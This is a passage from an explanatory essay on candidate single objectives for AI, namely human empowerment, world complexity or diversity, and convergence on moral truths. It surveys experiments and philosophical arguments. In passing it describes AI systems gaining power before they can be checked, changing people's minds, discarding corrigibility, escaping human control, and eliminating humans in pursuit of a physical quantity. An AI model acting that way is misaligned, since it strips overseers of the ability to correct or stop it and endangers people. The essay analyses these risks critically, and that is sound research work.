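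Cannell also expects this aim to remain useful even if people's values change a great deal over centuries, as they may, especially if people move their minds into computers, as he hopes. An AI built around today's values could hold them back, but power would still help them pursue almost any values they later held. He is also not worried that an AI would pursue empowerment until the measure no longer matched what people want, because over a long enough period the plans for nearly all goals include gaining power as a step.

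*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues that describes more exactly how far options serve all goals. Roughly, if the futures one action leads to include a match for every future a second action leads to, plus others, then the first action is best for more of the possible goals. Suppose a woman can enter a corridor with two rooms or one with three, and is equally likely to want any of the five rooms. The three-room corridor contains the room she wants 60% of the time, so an AI that steered her into it would be wrong 40% of the time. An AI that kept both corridors open would let her reach whichever room she wanted.

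The difference between offering people options and steering people towards them matters for Cannell's conclusion, because many things people want reduce their later options. Someone might want to spend her savings on a wedding or move permanently to a remote village. An AI that maximised her long-term empowerment would prefer that she did neither. Cannell accepts that maximising empowerment favours saving over spending. He suggests that the AI could give more weight to the near future, or rely on learned human values for the short term and on empowerment for the long term. The second suggestion would probably work better, but it requires the model of human values that empowerment was meant to make unnecessary.

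Critics also ask whether such an AI would make people hungrier for power so that they would gather more of it. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than people would find it easier to create wealth for them than to reshape their minds. Their present desires are therefore safe as long as changing them is harder. But he expects that people's minds might eventually limit their empowerment, and that the AI would then try to change their minds, which he thinks would probably be in their interest.

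He also acknowledges that an altruistic AI would need power of its own before it could help much, so for a while people could not tell it from a selfish one by what it said or did. He proposes to test AIs in simulated worlds, where the two kinds might behave differently sooner, and to examine their internal workings. But he sees little use for corrigibility in an AI that already has the right objective, so his plan depends heavily on those tests finding any mistake first.

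### Assistants in small worlds

Test results support a more modest part of Cannell's argument, which is that an assistant can help one person without a model of that person's goals.

Du and colleagues trapped a simulated person behind heavy blocks on a grid. The person headed straight for a goal. An assistant could move the blocks but could not see where the goal was. Some versions of the assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements. The empowerment version sampled 1,000 possible futures and counted how many different positions the person and the blocks could end up in. The table gives the results of 100 trials in which four blocks surrounded the person in the middle of the grid.

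| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither did anything more. The empowerment assistant avoided this because it didn't rely on a guess about the goal. However, it was slower, and goal inference worked better when the assistant had a short list of possible goals that included the right one.

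The same paper reports a test with 20 human players of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls. Players landed successfully in 33% of attempts when the copilot's reward included empowerment, and in 17% when it didn't. The copilot learned to steady the craft without being told to.

Both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the right place, though they could not see where that was, so the experiment did not test empowerment alone. Du and colleagues replaced true empowerment with a quicker estimate, which measured how widely the craft's final positions varied across ten random flights. They had to keep the weight on this estimate small, because when they raised it too far, the copilot ignored the player and hovered. A craft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground,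 so hovering preserved the player's other options but kept her from landing.

Franzmeyer and colleagues met the same problem in a world without human players. They trained a "leader" to fetch an apple, then trained a helper whose only reward was the number or variety of positions the leader could reach. In one layout, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead went and stood on the switch, and the leader got its apple. In another layout, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. Helpers that looked far ahead kept out of the way, but some that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end can reach few positions. The researchers also tested helpers using Du and colleagues' method in both layouts. These helpers opened the door when they looked 3 steps ahead but not 1 or 12, and they blocked the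 passage when they looked 3 or 12 steps ahead.

In a harder game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. Helpers that maximised the leader's choices did about as well as helpers rewarded directly for the apples. In a game of tag, three choice-maximising helpers protected the leader from its pursuers better than helpers that shared the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the leader's range of choices gave the helpers feedback at every moment, whereas the shared reward gave feedback mostly when the leader got caught.

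To make these larger games manageable, the researchers measured choice by how unpredictable the leader's next move was. The measure worked well in these games, but it cannot distinguish a leader with many good options from one that doesn't know what to do.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, addressed a different weakness of ordinary empowerment, which is that it counts every room a person could enter, including those she would never choose to. They used effective empowerment, which measures how much her actions affect the future when she behaves as she actually does. If four rooms are open but she visits only two, equally often, she has one bit instead of two, and opening a fifth room that she will never enter adds nothing. The assistant thus takes some account of what she wants without modelling it. Assistants trained this way helped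 their partners in a more complex version of the grid with obstacles and in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking video game. The measure can mislead when a person has firm habits. Someone who always goes straight to the kitchen has an effective empowerment of zero, because her next move is completely predictable.

### An assistant that stops at decisions

In the most realistic experiment so far, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to complete computer code as a programmer types. They reasoned that a programmer exercises little control while typing something predictable. If the assistant writes the predictable part and then stops, the programmer can spend her next keystrokes on code that depends on her choices.

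Their method needs only a collection of finished programs, with no ratings from users. It cuts a program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of each token (a short piece of text) that follows. It then trains the assistant to write these tokens, stopping before the product of their probabilities falls below a threshold.

Suppose the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60. Their running product is 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.83 and 0.50. With a threshold of 0.80, which the researchers used in their simulations, the assistant learns to write the first four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer. At that point she might be choosing which variable to use or which case to handle first.

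The connection with empowerment is an inequality. The effective empowerment of her next token is the mutual information between that token and the later text, and this can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

I(next token ; later text | text so far) ≤ H(next token | text so far)

A predictable token must therefore have low effective empowerment. But a token can also be hard to predict and still make little difference, as is often true of variable names. So the method is sound when it identifies text the programmer can safely leave to the assistant, but it may also stop where she has nothing important to decide.

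In a double-blind study, 18 people compared an assistant trained with the empowerment method to the same model without that training. The second assistant's suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Each person worked on one of two Python problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable would occur 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015).

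They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions, compared with 6.18% of the other's, a 31% higher rate. They also deleted fewer characters per accepted suggestion (9.6 compared with 12.9). Eleven of the 18 found its suggestions more relevant, but this could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

Much of the benefit seems to have come from making fewer and shorter suggestions. The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with about 333 from the untrained assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. On those averages, people accepted about 17 suggestions from the empowerment assistant and 21 from the untrained one, so they preferred the assistant that gave them less text and interrupted them less. Another method that taught the model when to stop might have pleased them as much, but the study can't settle this because it compared the empowerment assistant only with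 an untrained one.

The researchers compared the empowerment method with other training methods in simulation. A larger language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer on 554 competition problems, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and adding a few tokens of its own. It solved nearly three times as many problems (192% more on average) with the empowerment assistant as with one trained by ordinary imitation to write a continuation. Gemma had also written the programs the assistants learned from, although the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also titled *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, describes the method as learning from human-written text. An assistant trained on Gemma's programs might suit Gemma unusually well, but the advantage persisted when a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, played the programmer, so this is less likely to be the whole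 explanation.

These were all competition problems, where a programmer works alone and a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of her time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found that, in other settings, helping one person can leave a bystander with fewer options. Ellis and colleagues also warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would become a general power-seeker. Their assistant works for the programmer because they based its objective on the influence of her next keystroke rather than the assistant's.

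## The case for maximising complexity or diversity

The designer of an empowering assistant has to choose whose options it will increase, and other people may lose some of theirs. An objective that scores the richness of the whole world seems to avoid this problem, because the world includes everybody. Its advocates hold that a rich, varied world is good in itself, or that it reliably contains good things such as forests, languages, music and people. An AI that maximised richness would then protect life and culture, since clearing a forest or letting a language die makes the world less varied. This objective rewards structure whether or not anyone studies it, whereas Schmidhuber's curious agent is rewarded for discovering structure.

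### Information ethics

The philosopher Luciano Floridi built a moral theory, information ethics, on a view of this kind. He treats everything that exists as an informational object and calls the whole collection the infosphere. The basic wrong is "entropy", his term for any destruction, corruption or impoverishment of these objects. On this view, someone who burns the only dictionary of a dead language does wrong even if nobody would ever have opened it.

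*Entropy-based Information Ethics* sets out the theory's four laws. People ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere, and they ought to prevent it, remove it, and promote "information welfare" by increasing the quantity, quality and variety of information. These four duties don't yet form a single objective. To combine them, somebody would have to decide what counts as quality and how much quantity is worth giving up for it.

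Critics object that Floridi's theory protects too much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory gives rivers, databases and stones "rights" that people ought to respect. Floridi's supporters can reply that these rights are minimal, so stronger claims override them. But a person and a stone both exist, so existence alone can't explain why the person's claim is stronger.

Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, objects that entropy depends on which feature one measures. Books shelved by colour have low entropy in colour and high entropy in subject, and reshelving them by subject reverses this. Zenil adds that low entropy can simply mean triviality, as on a shelf of identical books. Floridi's entropy, however, is not the entropy of physics or of Shannon's formula, which answers much of Zenil's complaint but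 leaves an AI with no formula to maximise.

Capurro, in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, calls the infosphere "a Platonic phantasy". He thinks people today tend to understand things as digital information, but that this doesn't show that things ultimately are information. If he is right, an AI that maximised the infosphere would be pursuing a goal based on one period's way of describing the world.

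### Causal entropic forces

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, start from physics and do supply a formula. A stretched rubber band pulls back because its long molecules have far more tangled arrangements than straight ones, and random jostling carries them towards the tangled ones. Physicists call this an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer propose a similar force that depends on possible futures and pushes a system towards states from which a greater variety of paths leads onward. They measure this variety as

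S(X, τ) = −k ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

Here x(0) is the present state, x(t) is one path the system might follow during the next τ seconds, and Pr is the probability of that path. The integral covers every path that starts from x(0), and X is the name for that whole set of paths. Boltzmann's constant, k, only sets the units, so this is the ordinary entropy formula applied to entire futures. The force is then

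F(X₀, τ) = T ∇S(X, τ), taken at the present state X₀

The gradient ∇S gives the direction in which S rises fastest and how steeply it rises, and T sets the strength of the force.

Suppose a particle is in a corridor of five squares. Each second it moves left or right with equal probability, except at either end, where it has to turn back. Over two seconds, a particle that starts in the middle square has four equally likely paths, which gives 2 bits of entropy. Starting one square from the middle gives 1.5 bits, and starting at an end gives 1 bit. The force therefore pushes the particle towards the middle.

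Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems of this sort. In one, a particle in a box moved to the centre. In another, a cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it, although the force acted only on the cart. In a third, a puzzle based on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, freeing another disc stuck inside.

The last puzzle copied experiments in which two animals have to pull both ends of a rope together. Two discs in separate compartments, each under its own force, lined themselves up and pushed down at the same moment on two handles joined by a string, which brought a third disc within reach. The researchers had chosen the masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone, and each disc gained new possible futures when it succeeded. The simulation doesn't show whether a disc would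 give up any of its own futures for the other's sake.

The formula could extend its protection to other people because it measures the variety of paths over every moving part of the system, including parts that the force doesn't act on. An agent that followed it in a town would gain from the many different lives the townspeople might lead. But it would gain in the same way from a machine that rolled dice all day, because path entropy counts in full the uncertainty that an agent's actions don't control, which empowerment subtracts.

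The researchers who proposed the theory did not present it as a theory of kindness either. They suggest that agents of this type compete "to consume future histories", much as organisms compete for material resources. Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* described the theory as saying that intelligence arises from an impulse to seize control of future events. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* reported that the theory also explains how a superintelligence might come to dominate the world.

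Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, doubts that the formula explains the simulations. In the corridor, variety falls near the ends because the particle has only one possible move there. In the published simulations, the random kicks are equally strong everywhere, and a particle that hits a wall bounces off elastically, following a mirror image of the path it would otherwise have taken. Kappen finds that if time advances in steps, each step then adds the same amount of uncertainty wherever the particle starts, so S is equal everywhere and the force is zero. In continuous time, the entropy becomes infinite unless it is measured relative to a reference system, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify.

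Their paper partly answers Kappen's objection, because its derivation gives zero probability to any path that leaves the permitted region. Kappen accepts that walls that absorb particles could restore the force, but then the walls would produce all of the interesting behaviour. He also allows that the tool and cooperation results might hold if some of the system's moving parts are unobserved, so his objection is strongest against the particle and pole examples.

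Other researchers have used the formula without the claim about intelligence. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) uses it to describe how many routes lead out of a situation such as a poverty trap, and avoids any "prescriptive ambitions".

### The diversity of states

The most ambitious proposal is from a reader who replied online to Cannell's case for empowerment, and it is that an AI should maximise the diversity of states in the universe, counted over the whole of the past and future. The reader worried that an AI that maximised people's power instead would forbid them to retire to the mountains.

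This proposal depends on a long time span. An AI that looked only a year ahead might find that destroying a city produced plenty of new states. But over millions of years, living ecosystems and cultures could produce states that nothing else would, and there is no shortcut to some of them. The AI would have to weigh the states that each action creates against all those it prevents. It also couldn't be sure which unusual way of life might lead to something new, so it would have a reason to let people live in ways that look inefficient.

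Much then depends on what makes two states different. The reader considers 0123456789 more diverse than 1010101010, and a cat more different from a chair than from a dog. Shannon's formula, applied only to how often each digit appears, matches the first judgment, giving 3.32 bits per digit for the first string and 1 bit for the second. But it also gives 3.32 bits per digit for 7203951846 or any other shuffling of the ten digits, and it can't be used to compare cats, dogs and chairs until someone supplies a scale of similarity. The proposal also lets designers add layers that refer to human well-being and moral rules. Those layers specify values explicitly, and diversity takes priority over them when they conflict.

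### Four measures of a book

Suppose three books each contain 500,000 characters from a keyboard with 32 symbols. One book is blank, a monkey typed another at random, and the third is a novel. Each random character has 5 bits of entropy, so the monkey's book has 2.5 million bits. Spelling, grammar and plot make much of the novel's text easy to guess. If they reduce the average to 1.5 bits per character, the novel has 750,000 bits.

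Shannon entropy is strictly a property of the source that produces a text, while Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the text itself. Bennett explains in *Complexity in the Universe* that the two nearly agree on average for any source with a short description. They therefore share the fault of being highest for sequences of coin tosses.

Charles Bennett proposed logical depth to avoid this. An object's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce it from a near-shortest program. A short program fills the blank book with spaces almost at once. The monkey's book has no pattern to exploit, so its shortest program stores the whole text and prints it, which is also quick. A near-shortest program for the novel would have to use everything that makes the text predictable, perhaps including the history of its language, and could take a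 very long time to run.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed another measure, effective complexity, which is the length of a compact description of an object's regularities, leaving out its random details. The blank book has one rule ("every character is a space"), as does the monkey's ("every symbol is equally likely"), while the novel takes many rules to describe.

| Measure | Blank book | Random characters | Novel |
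|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | 0 | 2.5 million bits | 750,000 bits |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Very low | About 2.5 million bits | About 750,000 bits |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Probably high |
| Effective complexity | Low | Low | High |

An AI that maximised Shannon entropy or Kolmogorov complexity would replace a novel with random noise, and would also replace its readers with noise if it could. If it maximised logical depth or effective complexity instead, it would have a reason to keep the novel.

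These two measures can still disagree. Bennett's *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) criticises measures that count bits, as effective complexity does, because an object's size limits its score, even though a microscopic fossil can be evidence of an immensely long evolution. He also imagines an Earth on which a short program made all the choices that chance made on ours. Its animals would be about as deep as real ones, but describing them would take very few bits. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) points out that some highly organised objects have low depth, because their organisation lies in how much information they contain and takes little computation to produce. Another difficulty with effective complexity is that somebody has to decide which features of the novel are regularities and which are accidents.

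### Depth as a moral standard

In *Universal Ethics*, Vidal and Delahaye base an ethics on logical depth. They want a standard that any intelligent being could use, including a machine or an extraterrestrial, and propose three rules: preserve organised complexity, increase it, and promote whatever does either. On this view, killing a person is wrong because it destroys a structure that took a very long history to produce, and the last members of a species deserve special care because nobody could recover what would disappear with them.

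Bennett's slow growth law supports this reasoning. He proved that a fast process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, except with low probability. If an AI destroyed every living thing, it couldn't quickly recreate the lost depth starting from bare rock.

However, extra copies add little depth, because copying is fast. In Bennett's example, one bacterium greatly increases the depth of a flask of sterile broth, and the billions that grow from it add very little. A single DNA molecule contains evidence of evolution's long history. An AI that maximised total depth might therefore achieve most of its objective by keeping a few frozen samples. The samples needn't be alive, since Bennett counts a dead body, a book and a fossil as complex.

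Vidal and Delahaye can answer that the living will create more complexity, which their second and third rules protect. This makes people valuable as producers of complexity, and Zenil points out that they could become irrelevant if something else produced depth more efficiently. He also notes that Bitcoin mining performs enormous computations, and so adds depth to the world with no evident benefit. Vidal and Delahaye, however, cite Bitcoin's transaction record as a case where depth and value go together. Zenil also says the measure can't be used to decide whether to kill a neighbour, because the killing may or may not increase depth.

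The measure also has to combine the depths of many people or places. Suppose an AI can leave one town with a depth of 9 and its neighbour with 1, or give both a depth of 4. It prefers the unequal pair if it adds the depths (10 against 8) or counts only the deepest town (9 against 4). It prefers the equal pair if it counts only the shallowest town (4 against 1) or multiplies the depths (16 against 9). Vidal and Delahaye list these four methods and a fifth, which measures the depth of everything together so that duplicates count only once. They don't choose among them, and correctly observe that the same choice arises in any theory that measures value. Logical depth doesn't settle this choice, because it is a moral one.

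They add another value from outside their standard when they discuss equality. Applied strictly, the standard would rank a genius above an average person. They assume that people have equal worth anyway, because the alternative would create serious social and political difficulties. They also say that people should prefer totalitarian societies if those were better at preserving and creating complexity, though they think that democracies do better.

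### Tegmark's doubt

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the physicist Max Tegmark asks whether any physical quantity could do what these advocates want. He sees why they look for one, because a goal stated in terms of particles, energy or entropy would stay well defined however much the AI learned. By contrast, an AI told to maximise the number of souls that reach heaven would no longer have a meaningful goal if it learned that souls do not exist. The same could happen to "maximise the meaningfulness of human life", since evolution gave people words such as "good" and "interesting" and nothing guarantees that a superintelligence could define them exactly.

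Tegmark lists several quantities that could be maximised and finds none of them desirable as a goal. They include ordinary entropy, causal entropy, computing capacity, the ability to predict the future, the amount of consciousness, and the share of all matter that takes the form of one organism, such as humans or the bacterium *E. coli*. Maximising ordinary entropy leads to a uniform universe in which nothing changes. Tegmark thinks a meaningful universe must contain consciousness, but even that is too simple a goal, because a maximiser might prefer ten billion people in unbearable pain to nine billion happy ones.

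He concludes that humans appear to be "a historical accident" and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem. A superintelligent AI given such a problem could therefore do better by getting rid of them. This is only a presumption, because he hasn't examined every possible quantity. One goal on his own list is an exception, since an AI that maximised the share of matter in human form would certainly keep humans. But its designer would have had to define a human and choose humans over *E. coli*, and the goal would place no requirements on how those humans lived.

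### What a defender must supply

An AI also has to estimate whatever it maximises, and no program can compute logical depth exactly for every object. Bennett explains that it is possible, with exponential effort, to prove that an object is deep, but never to prove that one is shallow. This could make a cautious AI slow to destroy things, since it could never be certain that they were worthless. But the same doubt would apply to a heap of gravel, so it would give people no special protection.

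Vidal and Delahaye reply that Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, yet programmers use approximations of it. Researchers have begun to approximate depth too, and *Ecosystem complexity through the lens of logical depth* tests a method on Daisyworld, a simple simulation of a planet and its life. But Antunes and colleagues show that an object's depth can change drastically with a slight change in the definition's significance level, which sets how much longer than the shortest program a program may be. An approximation that is good enough to compare two simulated planets may also be unsafe to maximise, because a powerful AI would search for objects whose depth the approximation overestimates.

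The curious AI in the valley had to choose between a village and an observatory. An AI that maximised richness could also consider a vault containing the villagers' genomes, books and recorded songs. A defender of this objective needs a measure of richness that ranks the living village above both the observatory and the vault. They also need an estimate of that measure accurate enough that the village still ranks first after the AI has searched hard for something better.

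## The case that capable reasoners converge on moral values

Some philosophers have considered the argument that if there are truths about right and wrong, a good enough reasoner should discover them, much as it discovers truths about physics, and then act on them. Unlike a defense of curiosity or richness, this argument doesn't have to show that people score highly on a chosen measure. It would also explain why a truth-seeking Grok would care about human consciousness, which Musk couldn't explain when Patel asked him.

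### Three premises and a conclusion

The argument runs as follows:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks about them.
2. A sufficiently good reasoner will come to know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
4. Therefore, a system built only to reason well will become moral.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung credits the argument to Olle Häggström, a mathematician who himself takes the danger from AI seriously. The premise about truth is moral realism. On this view, it is a fact that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and it would remain a fact even if everyone approved of it. The premise about knowledge denies moral scepticism, the view that nobody can know moral truths even if there are any. The premise about motivation is motivational internalism, which externalists reject because they think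 a person can know that she ought to give to charity and feel no inclination to do so.

Suppose an AI runs a dam, and its only objective is to generate electricity. It would generate the most by opening the gates tonight, which would drown a family camping downstream. The family is safe only if moral truths exist, the AI can discover them, and discovering them motivates it to act on them. If only the last premise fails, the AI opens the gates knowing that this is wrong.

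Each premise has respectable support. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism. The figure was 41% for internalism and 45% for externalism. If opinions on the two questions were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both realism and internalism. The real share is probably lower, since Dung expects realists to be externalists more often than other philosophers.

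### Hume, Kant and general intelligence

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers traced the disagreement about AI back to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought that a being could have any values, however rational it was, which supports the orthogonality thesis. Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if intelligence brings rationality with it, then machines would become more moral as they became more intelligent. They might reject the values their makers gave them. People would then lose influence over the machines' values, but the result might be better.

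Chalmers leaned towards Hume, though he wasn't certain. He pointed out that intelligence might grow without rationality, and that Kant's idea of rationality may already include morality. In that case, a machine could be brilliant at everything else and still lack that kind of rationality. According to a 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog, Kantian convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A short-sighted machine might be superhumanly efficient at getting its way without being such an agent.

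Some evidence from human beings supports Kant's side. In a plain-language summary of his paper, also titled *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria. But many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and had reason to fear for their jobs and lives, so their departure is weak evidence of moral insight. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung also discusses, relies on evidence about psychopaths, whose moral failings go along with other cognitive deficits. He suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to remove an AI's moral sense without damaging its general intelligence. Railton claims only that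 the two abilities may tend to develop together, not that every superintelligence must be moral.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. The argument rests on two claims, that a superintelligent AI would escape human control and that it could have any goal. They think "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. The claim that it could have any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

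Existing chess programs play far better than any human but aren't dangerous, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a program would have to reason about the world outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone switches it off. But people who think beyond a game can also ask what the game is for. An adult playing against a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon argue that it is arbitrary to suppose a machine could consider the electricity supply and its opponent's psychology but not whether winning matters.

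Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from believing that. For this program, "bad" would mean "leading to fewer wins at Go", so killing everyone would be bad only if it led to fewer wins.

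The same difficulty arises when a machine evaluates a new goal, because it needs a standard of what is better. Its existing standard is its present goal, which switching would usually serve badly. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine that maximised paperclips couldn't appeal to a deeper standard. Häggström answered that the deeper standard would then have been its real goal from the start. He allows exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI orders the machine to switch its goal to protecting ecosystems. The more powerful AI promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine obeys and to destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine changes its goal because doing so serves its original one.

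Müller and Cannon are right that an AI capable of taking over the world could question its goals. But they don't show that it would decide in people's favour, and they accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage. Häggström admits that his own reply also has a gap, because it treats "bad" as relative to whatever the agent wants. The dispute therefore depends on whether some things are bad in themselves and whether seeing this can change what an agent wants. If both are true, the program might still give up Go.

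### Finding moral truths and acting on them

An AI that only seeks information might never have a reason to settle moral questions. Suppose it considers two hypotheses, that cruelty is wrong and that cruelty is permissible, and both predict the same observations. By Bayes' rule, nothing the AI observes can then change their relative probabilities, so it expects to gain no information about which is true. The AI would study what people believe about cruelty, because those beliefs help predict what people say and do, but it would not be rewarded for working out whether the beliefs are right.

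Some realists think that moral truths are natural facts, such as facts about what makes creatures suffer, and these facts affect what an agent observes. If so, a curious AI would learn them along with everything else. But knowing which acts cause suffering would not protect anyone unless it also affected what the AI does.

Dung argues that internalism doesn't guarantee this effect. He considers amoralists, who understand morality very well in theory but are completely unmoved by it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but never feels bound by it. Internalists usually accept that such people can exist, but deny that the professor is making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses words like "ought" only to report what other people call obligatory.

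The AI at the dam could write a flawless essay on why it would be wrong to drown the campers and then open the gates. An externalist would say that it knew this was wrong and did not care, while a strict internalist would say that it never truly judged the act to be wrong, but the campers drown on both accounts. If recognising a moral truth includes being motivated by it, an AI can be intelligent enough to answer every ethical question correctly and still not recognise a moral truth. Internalism can therefore be true without helping the argument, because it makes moral knowledge harder to attain.

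Many internalists hold weaker views, on which moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or on which other motives can outweigh it. An AI might not meet these conditions, or might feel a slight reluctance to do wrong and do it anyway. A moral realist can also reject internalism altogether, and be certain that a superintelligence would know moral truths without expecting it to act on them. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* also raises the possibility that an AI which adopted several goals through moral reasoning would be unable to act because those goals conflicted.

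### Goals that need interpreting

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, offers a way round these difficulties that doesn't start from moral truths. He begins by noting that most goals are vague. A machine told to maximise paperclips would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips with no paper left to hold. If paperclips have to be useful, the machine has a reason to keep paper and people. No programmer could answer all such questions beforehand, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.

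Petersen argues that people learn final goals, the goals they pursue for their own sake, all the time. This seems impossible, because learning means correcting mistakes against some standard, and if a machine had a standard for correcting its final goal, that standard would be its final goal instead. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He answers that the standard can be coherence. Someone who wants a happy life, for example, has to work out what happiness would consist of for her, and she looks for an answer that fits with her other wishes and with what she knows about the world. Coherence among all of these is substantial enough to guide her reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

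Coherence also has to hold over time. Petersen borrows an example that Derek Parfit invented and Sharon Street developed. In it, a woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks she hardly counts as a single agent, and that to be one she would have to treat her future selves as partners.

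Software can copy, split and merge, so an AI would see no sharp difference between its future self and a descendant that carried on its goal. It would expect its descendants to pursue what it had been aiming at. Petersen argues that it would likewise see itself as carrying on what its designers had been aiming at, and that the designers' goals are not sharply separate from other people's. An AI that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very like ethics.

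The step back to the designers, which is Petersen's own addition, is the weakest. Wanting successors to share one's goals doesn't commit anyone to sharing their predecessors' goals. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family farm may understand their wish perfectly, become a doctor, and hope that her own children will study medicine. Petersen can reply that the doctor already knows what she wants, while an AI that is still working out its goal has little besides its designers' goals to guide it. He accepts that coherence by itself would not be enough. The philosopher Allan Gibbard has described a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering.

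Petersen makes an exception for goals simple enough to need no learning. This exception matters for single objectives because information gain and empowerment are formulas, which leave little to interpret once someone has chosen the sensors, the actions and the horizon. Petersen says that if a precise, simple goal can drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". An AI told in plain words to make the world richer, however, would have to infer what its makers meant by "richer", so their values would shape its goal even though nobody had listed them.

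He puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument needs several plausible claims to be true together.

### How far reflective agents would agree

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider whether most people with power would arrive at an accurate view of what is good and act on it, given good conditions and superintelligent advisers. They think this is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true.

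If there is a correct moral view, the essay predicts that it would strike most people as strange or even alien. On an externalist account, people could accept this view and carry on as before. The essay estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return, so becoming far richer may not make people act on their principles. On an internalist account, people might avoid learning a moral truth because it would change what they want, much as some avoid lectures about charity. An AI that wanted to protect its present goal would have the same reason to stay ignorant, and that reason would be stronger the more the knowledge could change it.

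If there are no independent moral truths, the moral views people reach depend on the views they start with and how they choose to reflect. Suppose two people both reason their way to classical utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total of pleasure minus suffering. They still have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Resolving inconsistencies and factual disputes won't settle all of these questions.

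Existing moral agreement is weak evidence that people will agree more in the future. Much of it concerns the all-purpose goods in Cannell's argument, such as health and wealth, and people's plans may diverge once everyone has plenty of these. Forethought compares this with two people who set out from the same spot and are bound to be close together after ten metres, but may not be after a hundred miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moral progress doesn't prove much either, since people who hold modern values will naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction.

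Moorhouse and MacAskill, however, ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, which they believe requires hitting a narrow target. Reasoners could miss that target by a long way and still agree that drowning campers is wrong. The essay therefore gives less reason to expect cruelty from a reflective AI than its general pessimism might suggest. Its doubts about motivation, though, apply to simple moral rules as much as to refined ones.

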